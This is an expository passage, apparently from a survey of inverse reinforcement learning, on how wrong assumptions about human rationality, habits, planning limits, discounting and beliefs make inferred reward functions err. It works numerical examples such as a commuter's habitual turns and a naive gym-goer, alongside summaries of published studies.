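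Under the first hypothesis a left turn has a probability of 1/(1 + e), or 27 per cent. Under the second it has a probability of e/(1 + e), or 73 per cent. Each left turn therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis by e, and ten of them multiply the odds by

e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000.

An observer who started out a thousand to one sure of her real preference would favour the wrong one after seven mornings. More data makes the error worse, because her left turns are a habit, and the evidence from twenty mornings favours the wrong answer by nearly 500 million to one. If the left turns were random slips, a hundred mornings would contain about 27 of them, and the other 73 would be enough to identify her preference correctly.

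Lowering β does not solve the problem. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary from state to state, which suits a commuter who is half asleep at home and alert at the office. But no β, however low, makes the worse action more likely than the better one. At a β of zero the driver chooses between left and right at random, so the probability of ten left turns in a row is 1 in 1,024, whereas a strong preference for the left-hand road would make them almost certain.

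The observer does better with a model that includes the habit. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests one for robots that work with people, in which a person follows a habitual default policy with some probability and otherwise chooses by the Boltzmann formula. If the observer knows that the driver turns left out of habit on 90 per cent of mornings, ten left turns favour the wrong hypothesis by only 1.6 to 1. The observer has to learn about the habit from another source, because a preference would explain the turns just as well.

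### Eight biases in one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much harm such mistakes do. They used simulated agents, because with real people nobody knows the true reward function to compare the inferred one with. An optimal agent can find the value of each state by starting from a guess and repeating the Bellman update until the values settle:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

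where P is the transition function and the sum runs over the possible next states. Chan and colleagues produced eight biased agents by changing one part of this update at a time.

| Part changed | Bias | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Boltzmann rationality | A weighted average replaces the maximum, and the agent makes random slips |
| Transition function | Illusion of control | Outcomes seem more certain than they are |
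| Transition function | Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes, or bad ones, seem likelier than they are |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Large gains and losses count for less than their size, and losses can weigh more than gains |
| Sum of reward and future value | Extremal | The agent cares about the best moment, not the total |
| Discounting or number of steps | Two forms of myopia, and hyperbolic discounting | Near rewards count for too much |

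These agents acted in 20 randomly generated MDPs, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 steps at a time and calculated the probability of each candidate. Its score was the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. The loss is 0 if the observer is certain of the right answer and 4.16 if it spreads its belief evenly over the 64 candidates. The loss for a confident error has no upper limit. In the driver example, an observer who starts with even odds has a log loss of 0.69, which rises to 10 after ten left turns.

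When the observer assumed that every agent was Boltzmann-rational with a β of 10, using the wrong model hurt inference far more than any of the biases did under the right model. The observer could end up worse off than if it had never watched the agent. Some of this is probably due to the high β, which makes mistakes of any kind very unlikely under the model. With a β of 10, the driver's ten left turns would favour the wrong hypothesis by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. A lower β would have made the observer less confident about her preferences, but no more correct.

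An approximate model of the bias often prevented most of the harm. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer who mistook one form of myopia for the other. This agrees with what Hong and colleagues found when they gradually made their models more accurate. But each of Chan and colleagues' agents had exactly one bias, drawn from a list available to the observer. People have several biases at once, and psychologists have probably not found them all.

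### Why a known bias can reveal more than optimal behaviour

For seven of the eight biases, all except prospect bias, Chan and colleagues found some strength at which an observer with the right model learned more from the biased agent than from an optimal one. They had expected an optimal agent to be the easiest to learn from.

Behaviour carries information about a reward function only if a different reward function would have led to different behaviour. Suppose one action has a reward of θ and the other has a reward of zero. An optimal agent always takes the first, whether θ is 1 or 100. A Boltzmann-rational agent with a β of 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time if θ is 1, 88 per cent if θ is 2 and 95 per cent if θ is 3, so an observer with enough data can infer θ from the frequency. Chan and colleagues use this example to prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can identify the true reward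 function exactly, among any number of candidates, when optimal behaviour reveals nothing about which one is true.

Repeated mistakes can be just as informative. In one grid, a large reward lies beyond a hole in the ice and a smaller one lies nearer. An optimal agent walks round the hole to the large reward whether the smaller one is worth 0 or 1, so its path doesn't reveal the smaller reward's value. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so an observer who knows about the short horizon can tell the two cases apart. But an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality sees the walk to the nearer reward and concludes that it must be almost as good as the far one.

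The effect also appeared in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge into a lane with two slower cars while trying to hold its speed. The four possible reward functions differed in how much speed mattered. A car that planned seven steps ahead merged between the slower cars under all four reward functions, and the observer's log loss was 1.383, against 1.386 for guessing. A car that planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake when speed mattered enough. The observer's log loss for that car was 0.69, about what it would be if the observer had narrowed the four candidates down to two.

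The observer knew the planning horizon exactly in these tests, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an observer needs a precise model of a bias to gain from it. They also propose training people to act irrationally when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That might help an engineer who can choose the demonstrators, but not someone trying to understand people as they are.

### Mistakes that come from limited planning

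People often repeat a mistake because finding the best plan takes work, and the work is just as hard the next time. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) point out in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* that the Boltzmann formula can't represent this, because it makes an action's probability depend on its true value and not on how hard that value is to work out. They imagine an agent in a maze with a blue star and an orange star. It goes to the orange star when both are easy to find, but to the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to work out but not longer. An agent that can search only a few moves ahead would make both choices, but no reward function makes an optimal agent do so.

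Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, had already built an observer for such agents. They assume that the agent explores a randomly drawn number of possible states, carries out the most promising partial plan it finds, and then plans again. The observer keeps a collection of guesses about the goal and the current plan, extends each guess as it sees new actions, and gives more weight to the guesses that fit those actions.

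This lets the observer infer a goal from a failed attempt. In one test, an agent in a maze of locked doors wants a blue gem. It uses its only key on the first door in its way instead of collecting two other keys first, and can then never reach the gem. The observer still infers that it wanted the blue gem. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten such episodes and guessed the goals. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with this observer's and at 0.51 with those of an observer that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The Boltzmann observer made errors when agents turned back for a forgotten key, because it treated turning back as another random mistake.

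The gains in accuracy were less clear. The Boltzmann observer often failed because its calculations were too large to finish. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it the agents' routes in advance, their own observer ranked the true goal first more often in three of the four test settings after a quarter of the actions, but the Boltzmann observer did so in all four after three-quarters. The goals also came from short lists of 3 to 20. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) removes that limit by describing the agent's intention as a short computer program, but it still assumes a planner of limited ability.

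Jacob and colleagues infer the budget along with the goal. Their method works for any planning procedure that gives an answer whenever the agent stops it. One run at the largest budget passes through every smaller one, so the observer can test all budgets with no more computation than the largest requires. In mazes with five simulated agents, the method predicted 44 per cent of moves exactly, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered the agents' search depths almost perfectly, but those agents followed the same model that the observer assumed.

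The advantage nearly disappeared with real people. In chess, the method predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, against 43.8 per cent for an existing method that adjusts how far players trust their search. There was no clear gain in a game where one player describes a colour and the other picks it out. The inferred budgets did make sense, since they were larger for stronger chess players and for players with more time per move. Neither human task tested whether the method improves inferred preferences; in chess, for example, Jacob and colleagues assumed that players want to win.

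Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, infer rewards from human behaviour and let planning depth vary with the situation. They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. Their program learns one reward function and several policies for maximising it, each adding up rewards over a different number of steps. Another component estimates the planning depth a person is using in each state.

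| Share of actions predicted correctly | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, unlimited horizon | 55% | 63% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61% | 65% |
| Depth varies with the state | 65% | 72% |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 69% | 79% |

The reward functions changed much less than the predictions. The new method's reward functions had a correlation of 0.75 with the standard method's in the crossing task and 0.86 in the overtaking task. Two runs of the same method agreed about as closely, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.88. For these tasks, the standard assumption about planning seems to have distorted the predictions more than the inferred preferences. The participants' real preferences are unknown, so it is not possible to tell which reward functions are closer to them.

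Limited attention also produces repeated mistakes. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer from a person's actions which parts of a scene she tends to attend to. They applied the method to traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, though the drivers whose attention they estimated were computer programs.

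### Letting mistakes be consistent

A model of planning explains where one family of repeated mistakes comes from. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, take a more general approach and assume only that people are consistent. In the Boltzmann model the agent makes a fresh noisy choice at every step. Laidlaw and Dragan suppose instead that she makes one noisy choice among whole policies and then sticks to it:

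P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π)),

where π is a policy and J(π) is its expected discounted reward. Good policies are likelier than bad ones, as before, but now each action tells the observer something about the next. If someone has taken the second-best route to work for four days, the model predicts the same route on the fifth. The ordinary Boltzmann model, with a known reward function, still predicts the best route, however often she avoids it.

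There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate them in roughly the right proportions. They tested the resulting model on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted the players' next actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchens, although it had seen only the current game, which lasted under three minutes.

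In most of the recorded actions, however, the player stood still. A version of the model with no information about rewards also scored well by predicting that players would do nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those actions out, that version did badly and the Boltzmann model improved, but the new model still beat both. Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to cooperate with each model of a human player. Partners trained with the new model worked better with a simulated human in every kitchen. Giving those partners a memory of the human's earlier actions made little difference, which is odd if the benefit comes from adapting to a person's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that policies with memory were harder to train.

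In all these tests the model was given the reward function, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave inferring rewards to later work. They expect a model that predicts people better to infer their rewards better, but the driver example suggests that consistency alone is not enough. Suppose she faces the same choice every morning, with a discount factor of 0.9, and always turns the same way. Turning left every morning is then worth 10 units less to her than turning right every morning, because the loss of 1 recurs. With a β of 1, the first left turn favours the wrong preference by e¹⁰ to 1 and later turns add no evidence, so the observer reaches the same wrong conclusion as before, but sooner. A habit that loses reward becomes plausible only with a much lower β, such as 0.1, which gives odds of 2.7 to 1.

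### When a habit is sensible

Some of these apparent mistakes may not be mistakes, because thinking takes time and attention. A driver who reconsidered her route every morning might lose more than she gained. Psychologists call this view resource-rational analysis. *R^3-Bench* (2026) summarises it as treating thought as the best use of limited computational resources.

*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) gives a precise version. The agent has a default policy q and pays a cost for departing from it, equal to 1/κ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of her actual policy from the default. The policy with the highest expected reward after this cost is

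p(a) ∝ q(a) × exp(κU(a)),

where U(a) is the reward of action a. If the default is the same for every action, this is the ordinary Boltzmann formula with κ in place of β. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) lists several other derivations of the formula from the cost of processing information. So even the standard model can describe an agent who makes the best use of limited thought, as long as she has no habits.

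Suppose the driver's default is to turn left on 95 per cent of mornings, and κ is 1. She prefers the right-hand road by 1, which reduces her odds of turning left from 19 to 1 to 7 to 1, so she turns left on 87 per cent of mornings. Turning right every time would gain her 0.95 over her default but require 3.0 in effort. An observer who assumes an even default attributes the 7 to 1 odds entirely to preference and infers that she prefers the left-hand road by 1.9. The error of 2.9 is the effect of her default.

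Calling the habit rational therefore doesn't make the inferred reward function right. The function combines her opinion of the roads with the effort of breaking a routine, and an assistant should respond to those two things differently. A self-driving car spares her that effort, so it should turn right. A navigation app that only gives advice still requires the effort, so it may serve her better if it doesn't suggest the turn. Even then, the habit may be a mistake over a year despite being sensible on any one morning, since a few weeks of effort could give her a better default.

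Watching her on more mornings of the same kind cannot separate the two explanations, but watching her when she thinks more or less than usual might. If κ rose to 4, she would turn left on only 26 per cent of mornings, whereas someone who really preferred the left-hand road by 1.9 would take it almost every time. Kim and colleagues suggest a similar experiment for their own estimates, in which the same person decides with and without time pressure.

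An agent can repeat a mistake because it uses its computation badly, as well as because it has too little. *R^3-Bench* gave six leading language models several problems to solve on a shared budget, and found that models that worked on many of the problems did not necessarily divide their effort sensibly among them. In *BAGEN* (2026), five frontier models had to estimate what they would need to finish a task. They were too optimistic and recognised late that they were going to fail. An observer who assumed that such an agent makes the best use of its budget would take the effort it wastes on a hopeless task as evidence of how much it values the result.

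## Errors about how the agent weighs the future

An observer who is wrong about how much an agent cares about later rewards can misread her preferences even if she plans perfectly. The standard behavioural models all include a discount factor, and observers rarely have good grounds for the number they pick. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how fast people discount vary fairly widely. Behaviour alone does not normally reveal the discount factor either. According to Rawat and Rust, analysts can estimate it only if they restrict the reward function or have data from experts with different planning horizons.

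### A detour that depends on the discount factor

Skalse and Abate illustrate the danger with a three-state environment. The agent starts in s0 and has to end in s2, either directly or through s1, which takes one more step. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 0.5, the first leg of the detour gives 9 and the second gives −9. The detour is then worth 9 − 9γ, where γ is the discount factor. This is 0.9 when γ is 0.9 and 0.45 when γ is 0.95.

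An agent whose discount factor is 0.95 takes the direct route, because 0.5 is more than 0.45. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 calculates that anyone with these rewards would prefer the detour. When the agent takes the direct route, the observer has to reject the agent's true reward function and look for another.

Many other reward functions fit. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, so the observer can also infer from how often she chooses each route that the direct route is better by 0.05. The observer then accepts any reward function that gives this difference at a discount factor of 0.9, including both of the candidates below.

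| | First leg | Second leg | Direct route | Detour's value at 0.9 | Detour's value at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 9 | −9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Candidate A | 0.45 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Candidate B | −7.65 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

Candidate A gives the same preference as her true rewards under her own discount factor, but the opposite preference under the observer's. Candidate B gives the opposite preference under both discount factors. Her behaviour gives the observer no reason to choose A over B.

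Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor differs at all from the agent's, the observer's model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, so the inferred reward function is no longer guaranteed to be close to the true one. The theorem covers every behavioural model whose policy is unchanged by potential shaping with the model's own discount factor, including optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy. It applies wherever the agent's actions affect what happens next, whichever discount factor we use to compare the two reward functions.

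The proof uses potential shaping. Starting from any reward function, it adds γ₁x to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtracts x from the reward for the second. At a discount factor of γ₁, the two changes cancel. At γ₂, they change the detour's value by (γ₁ − γ₂)x. Since x can be any number, this change can outweigh everything else the agent cares about. A smaller error in the discount factor requires a larger x. To shift the detour's value by 0.45, x has to be 9 if the discount factors differ by 0.05, and 450 if they differ by 0.001.

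### Whether anyone has such rewards

An ordinary decision can involve the same numbers as a reward of 9 followed at once by a loss of 9, even though that example looks contrived. Suppose a visit to the dentist is a loss of 9 for someone, and she can postpone it by one step for a fee equivalent to a loss of 0.5. Postponing reduces her discounted loss by 9 − 9γ, where γ is her discount factor, so she should pay the fee if γ is 0.9 and go now if it is 0.95. Borrowing and saving also move a large amount from one time to another, and the decision depends on the small difference that the delay makes to its discounted value.

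Other decisions hardly depend on the discount factor. The commuter in the earlier example prefers cycling by a margin of 1 at any discount factor, because both journeys take equally long and have the same average reward on arrival. An observer who knew that her only other concern was the bus fare could use the wrong discount factor without harming the inference.

Prior knowledge of this kind is the main way to get around the theorem, because it can rule out the alternative reward functions that potential shaping creates. In the three-state example, requiring every reward to be between -1 and 1 would limit the error in the detour's value to 0.05. But it would also rule out the reward function of the woman who dreads the dentist. Skalse and Abate warn that any such restriction must still allow the true reward function.

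### A bound on the harm from short-sightedness

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reach a more hopeful result by assuming that only one setting of the reward parameters fits the behaviour best, and that the policies are strongly log-concave in those parameters. The first assumption rules out the ambiguity that potential shaping creates. It holds, for instance, if the observer of the three-state agent knows about the 9 and the −9 and has to infer only θ, the reward for going direct. The observer believes that the detour is worth 0.9 and sees that the agent prefers the direct route by 0.05, so it infers a θ of 0.95 instead of the true 0.5. This error of 0.45 is nine times the error in the discount factor. If the observer had assumed a discount factor of 0.94, the error in θ would have been only 0.09.

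For the general case, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence between the agent's policy and the policy that the model predicts for her true rewards. If the agent's discount factor is γ\* and the observer assumes γ̃, then

divergence ≤ 2 × |A| × R_max × |γ̃ − γ\*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)],

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. Under the two assumptions above, a limit on the divergence also limits the error in the inferred parameters.

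The constant is again too large for the bound to be informative. In the three-state example the bound is 360, while the actual divergence in s0, with a β of 1, is about 0.025. Much of the gap comes from the two factors in the denominator. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 20 at 0.95. The bound must hold even for endless tasks with large rewards at every step, whereas the detour ends after two steps.

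Hong and colleagues found much smaller errors with the short-sighted agents in their grids, where the observer had to infer only the value of the goal. A slightly wrong discount factor caused limited error in these cases, but the error can be arbitrarily large when the observer must infer the whole reward function and doesn't know how large the rewards might be.

### Discounting that reverses preferences

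Both results assume that the agent discounts exponentially, so that each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same fraction. Hyperbolic discounting better fits the data from experiments on people and animals. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. If k is 1, the first step of delay halves the weight, but the step from 30 to 31 reduces it by only 3 per cent.

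Such a person can change her mind just because time has passed. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) give the example of someone who would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, she takes the $100, which psychologists call a preference reversal. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals, so no single discount factor can reproduce her choices.

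Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show what a reversal does to a plan. A woman can buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1, or go home, which has a reward of 0. If she buys it, she can then exercise, for −16, and enjoy the benefits one step later, for 30. She can also go home without exercising. Her weights are 1/(1 + t). At the start, the whole plan is worth

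−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so she prefers it to going home. Once she has the membership, the exercise is immediate and the benefit is one step away. The rest of the plan is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home.

What she does depends on how she deals with this conflict, and Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent:

- A resolute agent keeps to the preferences she had at the start. She buys the membership and exercises.
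- A naive agent plans as if her preferences will stay the same, and makes a new plan at every step. She buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees what she will do later and chooses the best action given that. She knows that she would not exercise, so she goes home without buying.

With exponential discounting, all three are simply optimal agents.

A resolute agent may take different actions in the same state depending on how long ago she started, which a standard IRL policy cannot represent. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) argues that an earlier attempt to build hyperbolic discounting into reinforcement learning overlooked this dependence on time. An agent that accounted for it learned faster and collected more reward.

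### How a standard observer interprets the gym

To allow for random slips, Skalse and Abate give each kind of agent a Boltzmann version, which is more likely to take an action the higher the value it calculates for that action. Suppose β is 1 and an observer wants to infer the woman's benefit from exercise. The observer knows that the membership costs her 1 and the exercise 16, but assumes ordinary Boltzmann rationality with a discount factor of 0.9. The true benefit is 30 in every row below.

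| Agent | Buys the membership | Exercises after buying | Benefit inferred from buying | Benefit inferred from exercising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 73% | 88% | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| Naive | 73% | 27% | 20.2 | 16.7 |
| Sophisticated | 27% | 27% | 17.8 or less | 16.7 |

The observer underestimates the benefit in every case. With the naive agent, the observer can at least tell that the model is wrong, because her two decisions imply different benefits and no exponential discounter with these costs would behave as she does. But a benefit of 16.7, little more than half the true one, reproduces both of the sophisticated agent's frequencies exactly, so these frequencies give the observer no sign of the error.

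### What remains unknown when the observer has the right model

An observer who knows exactly how the woman discounts, and that she is naive, still cannot be sure what she wants. Suppose a second naive woman enjoys owning a gym membership (a reward of 1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it. At the start, her best plan is to buy the membership and go home, which is worth 1 more than not buying it. Once she has it, exercising is worth 1 less than going home. These differences are the same for the first woman, so both women buy the membership 73 per cent of the time and then exercise 27 per cent of the time.

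An exponential discounter with a discount factor of 0.9 and the first woman's rewards would buy the membership and exercise, for a total of 8.9. With the second woman's rewards, it would buy the membership and go home. An assistant that planned for the women this way would need to know which one it was helping.

Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is general. The policy of a Boltzmann-naive or Boltzmann-sophisticated agent determines her reward function only up to a modified kind of potential shaping, which subtracts the same number from the values she calculates for all the actions in a state. This leaves her choices unchanged, because they depend only on differences between those values. The new rewards have no simple formula, but one can find them by working backwards from the end of the task. Skalse and Abate do not have a matching result for resolute agents, whose dependence on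 time complicates the analysis.

They also prove that every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour in such an agent but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. This holds for all three kinds of agent and for almost any task that must end within a fixed number of steps. The exception is when the exponential discount factor equals the weight the agent gives to a reward one step away, which is 0.5 for the woman at the gym. Even then, some environments produce the same ambiguity unless the two ways of discounting agree at every delay that can occur.

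These results concern observers who know the agent's discount function. Skalse and Abate leave the effects of assuming the wrong function to later work and do not try to determine which of their three models best describes people.

### Leaving a task until the last day

An observer who misreads a delay can mistake someone who cares about a task for someone who is indifferent to it. In one simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1 on the day she does it and brings a reward R later. The reward shrinks very slightly with each day she waits, and she gets nothing if she misses the deadline. Alice does the work on the ninth day, although an optimal agent who cared enough to do it at all would do it on the first.

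The simulation compares two observers who infer R from her choices. One assumes that she is optimal apart from random slips. After six days of waiting, it is almost certain that the reward is worth less to her than the effort of the work. When she finally does the work, it infers that her choices were very noisy all along, and its estimate of R returns to about where it began. The other observer allows that she may discount hyperbolically, and it never becomes confident that she does not care about the reward.

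Suppose that R is 2.5 and arrives the day after she works, that her weights are 1/(1 + t), and that the small penalty for waiting is negligible. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or about 0.33, so she prefers to wait. If she is naive, she plans every day to work the next day, until the last day, when she can no longer postpone. She then works, because 0.25 is more than the 0 she would get from not working. Any R between 2 and 3 produces this pattern, even though the reward is then two to three times as large as the disutility of the work.

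But late completion is weak evidence of hyperbolic discounting, because someone may also wait in the hope of an easier day. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study this explanation using quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a simpler model of impatience. It discounts exponentially, but also multiplies the weight of everything after today by a present-bias factor, which is 1 for someone with no present bias.

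In one of their examples, two people have 30 days to pay a parking fine, and the trouble of paying varies randomly from day to day. One has no present bias, while the other has a present-bias factor of 0.8 and a different distribution of daily trouble. On each day, their probabilities of paying, if they have not yet paid, differ by less than half a percentage point. On the last day, both probabilities are just over 73 per cent.

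Heidhues and Strack prove a general version of this result. If the probability of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, then for any degree of present bias, some distribution of daily payoffs explains the record perfectly, whether the person is fully naive or sophisticated. An observer can therefore get a definite answer only by assuming something about the payoffs. The simulation of Alice relies on a strong assumption of this kind, that her work costs exactly 1 every day.

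Even a conventional assumption about payoffs can lead an observer to infer present bias in someone who has none. Heidhues and Strack simulated a person without present bias who had five chances to complete a task, with payoffs drawn from a uniform distribution. They gave the observer the exact probabilities of finishing, the mean and spread of the payoffs, and the correct long-run discount factor. When the observer assumed that the payoffs followed a normal distribution, the estimated present-bias factor was 0.82. With an extreme value distribution, the family that includes the Gumbel distribution behind the softmax, it was about 0.57. Both estimates are for an observer who assumes the person is sophisticated, and they barely change if the observer assumes she is naive.

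Richer data can help. An observer could ask each day how much the person would pay to keep the option of doing the task later. In Heidhues and Strack's example, five days of answers still revealed almost nothing about present bias, but twenty days gave a precise estimate, provided the observer already knew the long-run discount factor.

### Temptation on the way to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built a model that infers an agent's preferences and discounting together. It includes agents who do not discount, naive hyperbolic discounters and sophisticated ones, all with some random noise, and it updates the probability of each kind from observed behavior. It also allows for agents with false beliefs. The agents walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. Each restaurant has an immediate reward and a delayed one, so a restaurant can tempt an agent nearby even if its delayed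 reward is bad.

Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. This makes little sense whichever place she prefers, because another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. The observer concludes that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, since she set out for it, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnuts when she passed them. Beth, a sophisticated agent with similar preferences, reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

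The observer can therefore infer that someone prefers the option she chooses less often. Evans and colleagues showed it three trips by one agent, who ate doughnuts on two and took Beth's long route to the café on the other. The observer gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. An observer that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as noise.

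Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people to judge the same three trips, and 54 per cent chose the café. They describe this as agreement with the model, but 27 people against 23 is hard to distinguish from an even split. Clearer support comes from a separate experiment, in which 120 people were given evidence that the agent preferred the café and was fully informed about the restaurants. They rated temptation as the best explanation of both Alice's route and Beth's. These judgements show that the observer reasons somewhat as people do, but they can't show that its inferences are right, since the agents on the screen had no real preferences to check against.

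Adding hyperbolic discounting to the model is also risky. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) warns that any particular model of a bias is a big assumption, and that inference can go arbitrarily wrong if the assumption is false. For example, an observer who assumes that an agent discounts hyperbolically may conclude that it gave in to temptation when it ate a doughnut, even if it simply likes doughnuts.

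### Which of her preferences should count

Even if the observer has inferred the first woman's rewards correctly, an assistant that wants to help her still has to decide whether to get her to exercise. She would have said yes when she bought the membership, but would say no at the gym door.

Evans and colleagues aim to recover undiscounted preferences, which count a reward equally whenever it comes. By that standard she should exercise, since −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, and her earlier self agrees. But the standard can also conflict with what both of her selves want. With the same costs, the undiscounted total is positive if the benefit is above 17, but her earlier self would want to go only if it were above 27, and her later self only if it were above 32. If the benefit were 20, an assistant that ignored discounting would urge her to go to the gym even though she did not want to at any point before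 the benefit arrived.

There is a good case for the earlier self when the two disagree. From a distance, she gives the effort and the benefit weights of 1/2 and 1/3, whereas at the gym door the weights are 1 and 1/2, so the decision at the door depends more on which comes first. But the later self has to make the effort, and she may have learned something about it that the earlier self did not know. People sometimes bind themselves by setting deadlines or putting money into accounts they can't easily draw on, but this is weaker evidence for the earlier self than it seems, because the earlier self makes those arrangements.

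Regret would be better evidence of an agent's preferences, but actions alone do not reveal it. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An observer could predict every cigarette this person smokes and still be wrong about what the person values.

An assistant that sides with the earlier self still needs such evidence, as the example of the two naive women at the gym shows. When they buy their memberships, one wants someone to make her exercise later and the other wants to be left alone. They behave identically, so an assistant would have to ask each woman what she wants.

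## Errors about what the agent thinks its actions will do

Someone who plans perfectly can still choose badly if she is wrong about what her actions lead to. Suppose she can take a sure reward of 4 or gamble on a prize worth 5. She thinks the gamble succeeds 90 per cent of the time, so she values it at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and turns down the 4. In fact it succeeds half the time, so it is worth only 2.5.

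An observer who knows the true odds, and assumes that she knows them too, will mistake her error for a preference. At even odds the gamble beats a sure 4 only if the prize is worth more than 8, so the observer concludes that it is. More data make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error. If many people share her preferences and belief and are Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1, 62 per cent of them gamble. The observer infers from that frequency that the gamble is worth 0.5 more than the sure reward, which puts the prize at 9.

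An assistant that relies on this estimate will gamble on her behalf, because it values the gamble at 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. She then gets 2.5 on average instead of the 4 she could have had. The assistant knows the true odds, but this doesn't help her, because its overestimate of the prize's value exactly makes up for the lower odds.

Her choices depend only on the believed chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize. A belief of 90 per cent and a prize of 5 lead to the same behaviour as 50 per cent and 9, or 45 per cent and 10. An observer cannot tell these combinations apart, however many choices she makes between this gamble and sure rewards.

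When more than one reward is unknown, the observer also has to guess which of them to change. Suppose the commuter from the earlier examples believes that it rains on half of all mornings, when the true figure is 20 per cent. She cycles on only 15 per cent of mornings, and an observer who uses the true chance of rain has to lower her average reward for arriving by bicycle from 10 to 7. The observer could do this by deciding that arriving soaked is worth −13 to her instead of 2, or that arriving dry is worth 8.25 instead of 12. On a morning that is certain to be dry, an assistant would tell her to cycle in the first case and to take the bus in the second.

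People do seem to have false beliefs of this kind. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that people underestimate inertia when they predict how a thrown object will move, and that they overestimate their control over chance events. They model the second error, the illusion of control, by raising each outcome's probability to a power n and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With n = 2, a 60 per cent chance of success feels like 69 per cent, and with n = 4 it feels like 84 per cent. (An agent may also be wrong about which state she is in, which is a separate problem.)

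### Any error in the transition function removes the guarantee

Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's transition function differs from the one the agent plans with, even in one probability for one action in one state, the observer's model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The theorem covers every behavioural model whose policy stays the same under S'-redistribution with the model's own transition function. That includes all three standard models, and Skalse and Abate expect it to include almost any sensible one, because S'-redistribution never changes a policy's expected value.

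Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, and the observer gives the first a probability of p while the agent gives it q. Take any reward function, add (1 − p)k to the reward for the first outcome and subtract pk from the reward for the second. Under the observer's probabilities, the two changes cancel, but under the agent's, they change the action's expected reward by (q − p)k. Since k can be any number, this change can outweigh everything else in the reward function whenever p and q differ. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.51, a k of 100 changes the agent's expected reward by 1. If q is 0.501, the same change takes a k of 1,000.

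Skalse and Abate illustrate the theorem with a square grid that wraps around at the edges, so an agent who walks off the top comes back at the bottom. She can go up, down, left or right. Under exact movement, she goes in the direction she chose. Under slippery movement, she goes either in that direction or along one of the two neighbouring diagonals, with equal probability. The two reward functions below behave as Skalse and Abate describe.

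| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Moving straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Moving diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Moving straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Moving diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Moving straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Average for choosing right, slippery | 1 | 1 |
| Average for choosing right, exact | 1 | −1 |

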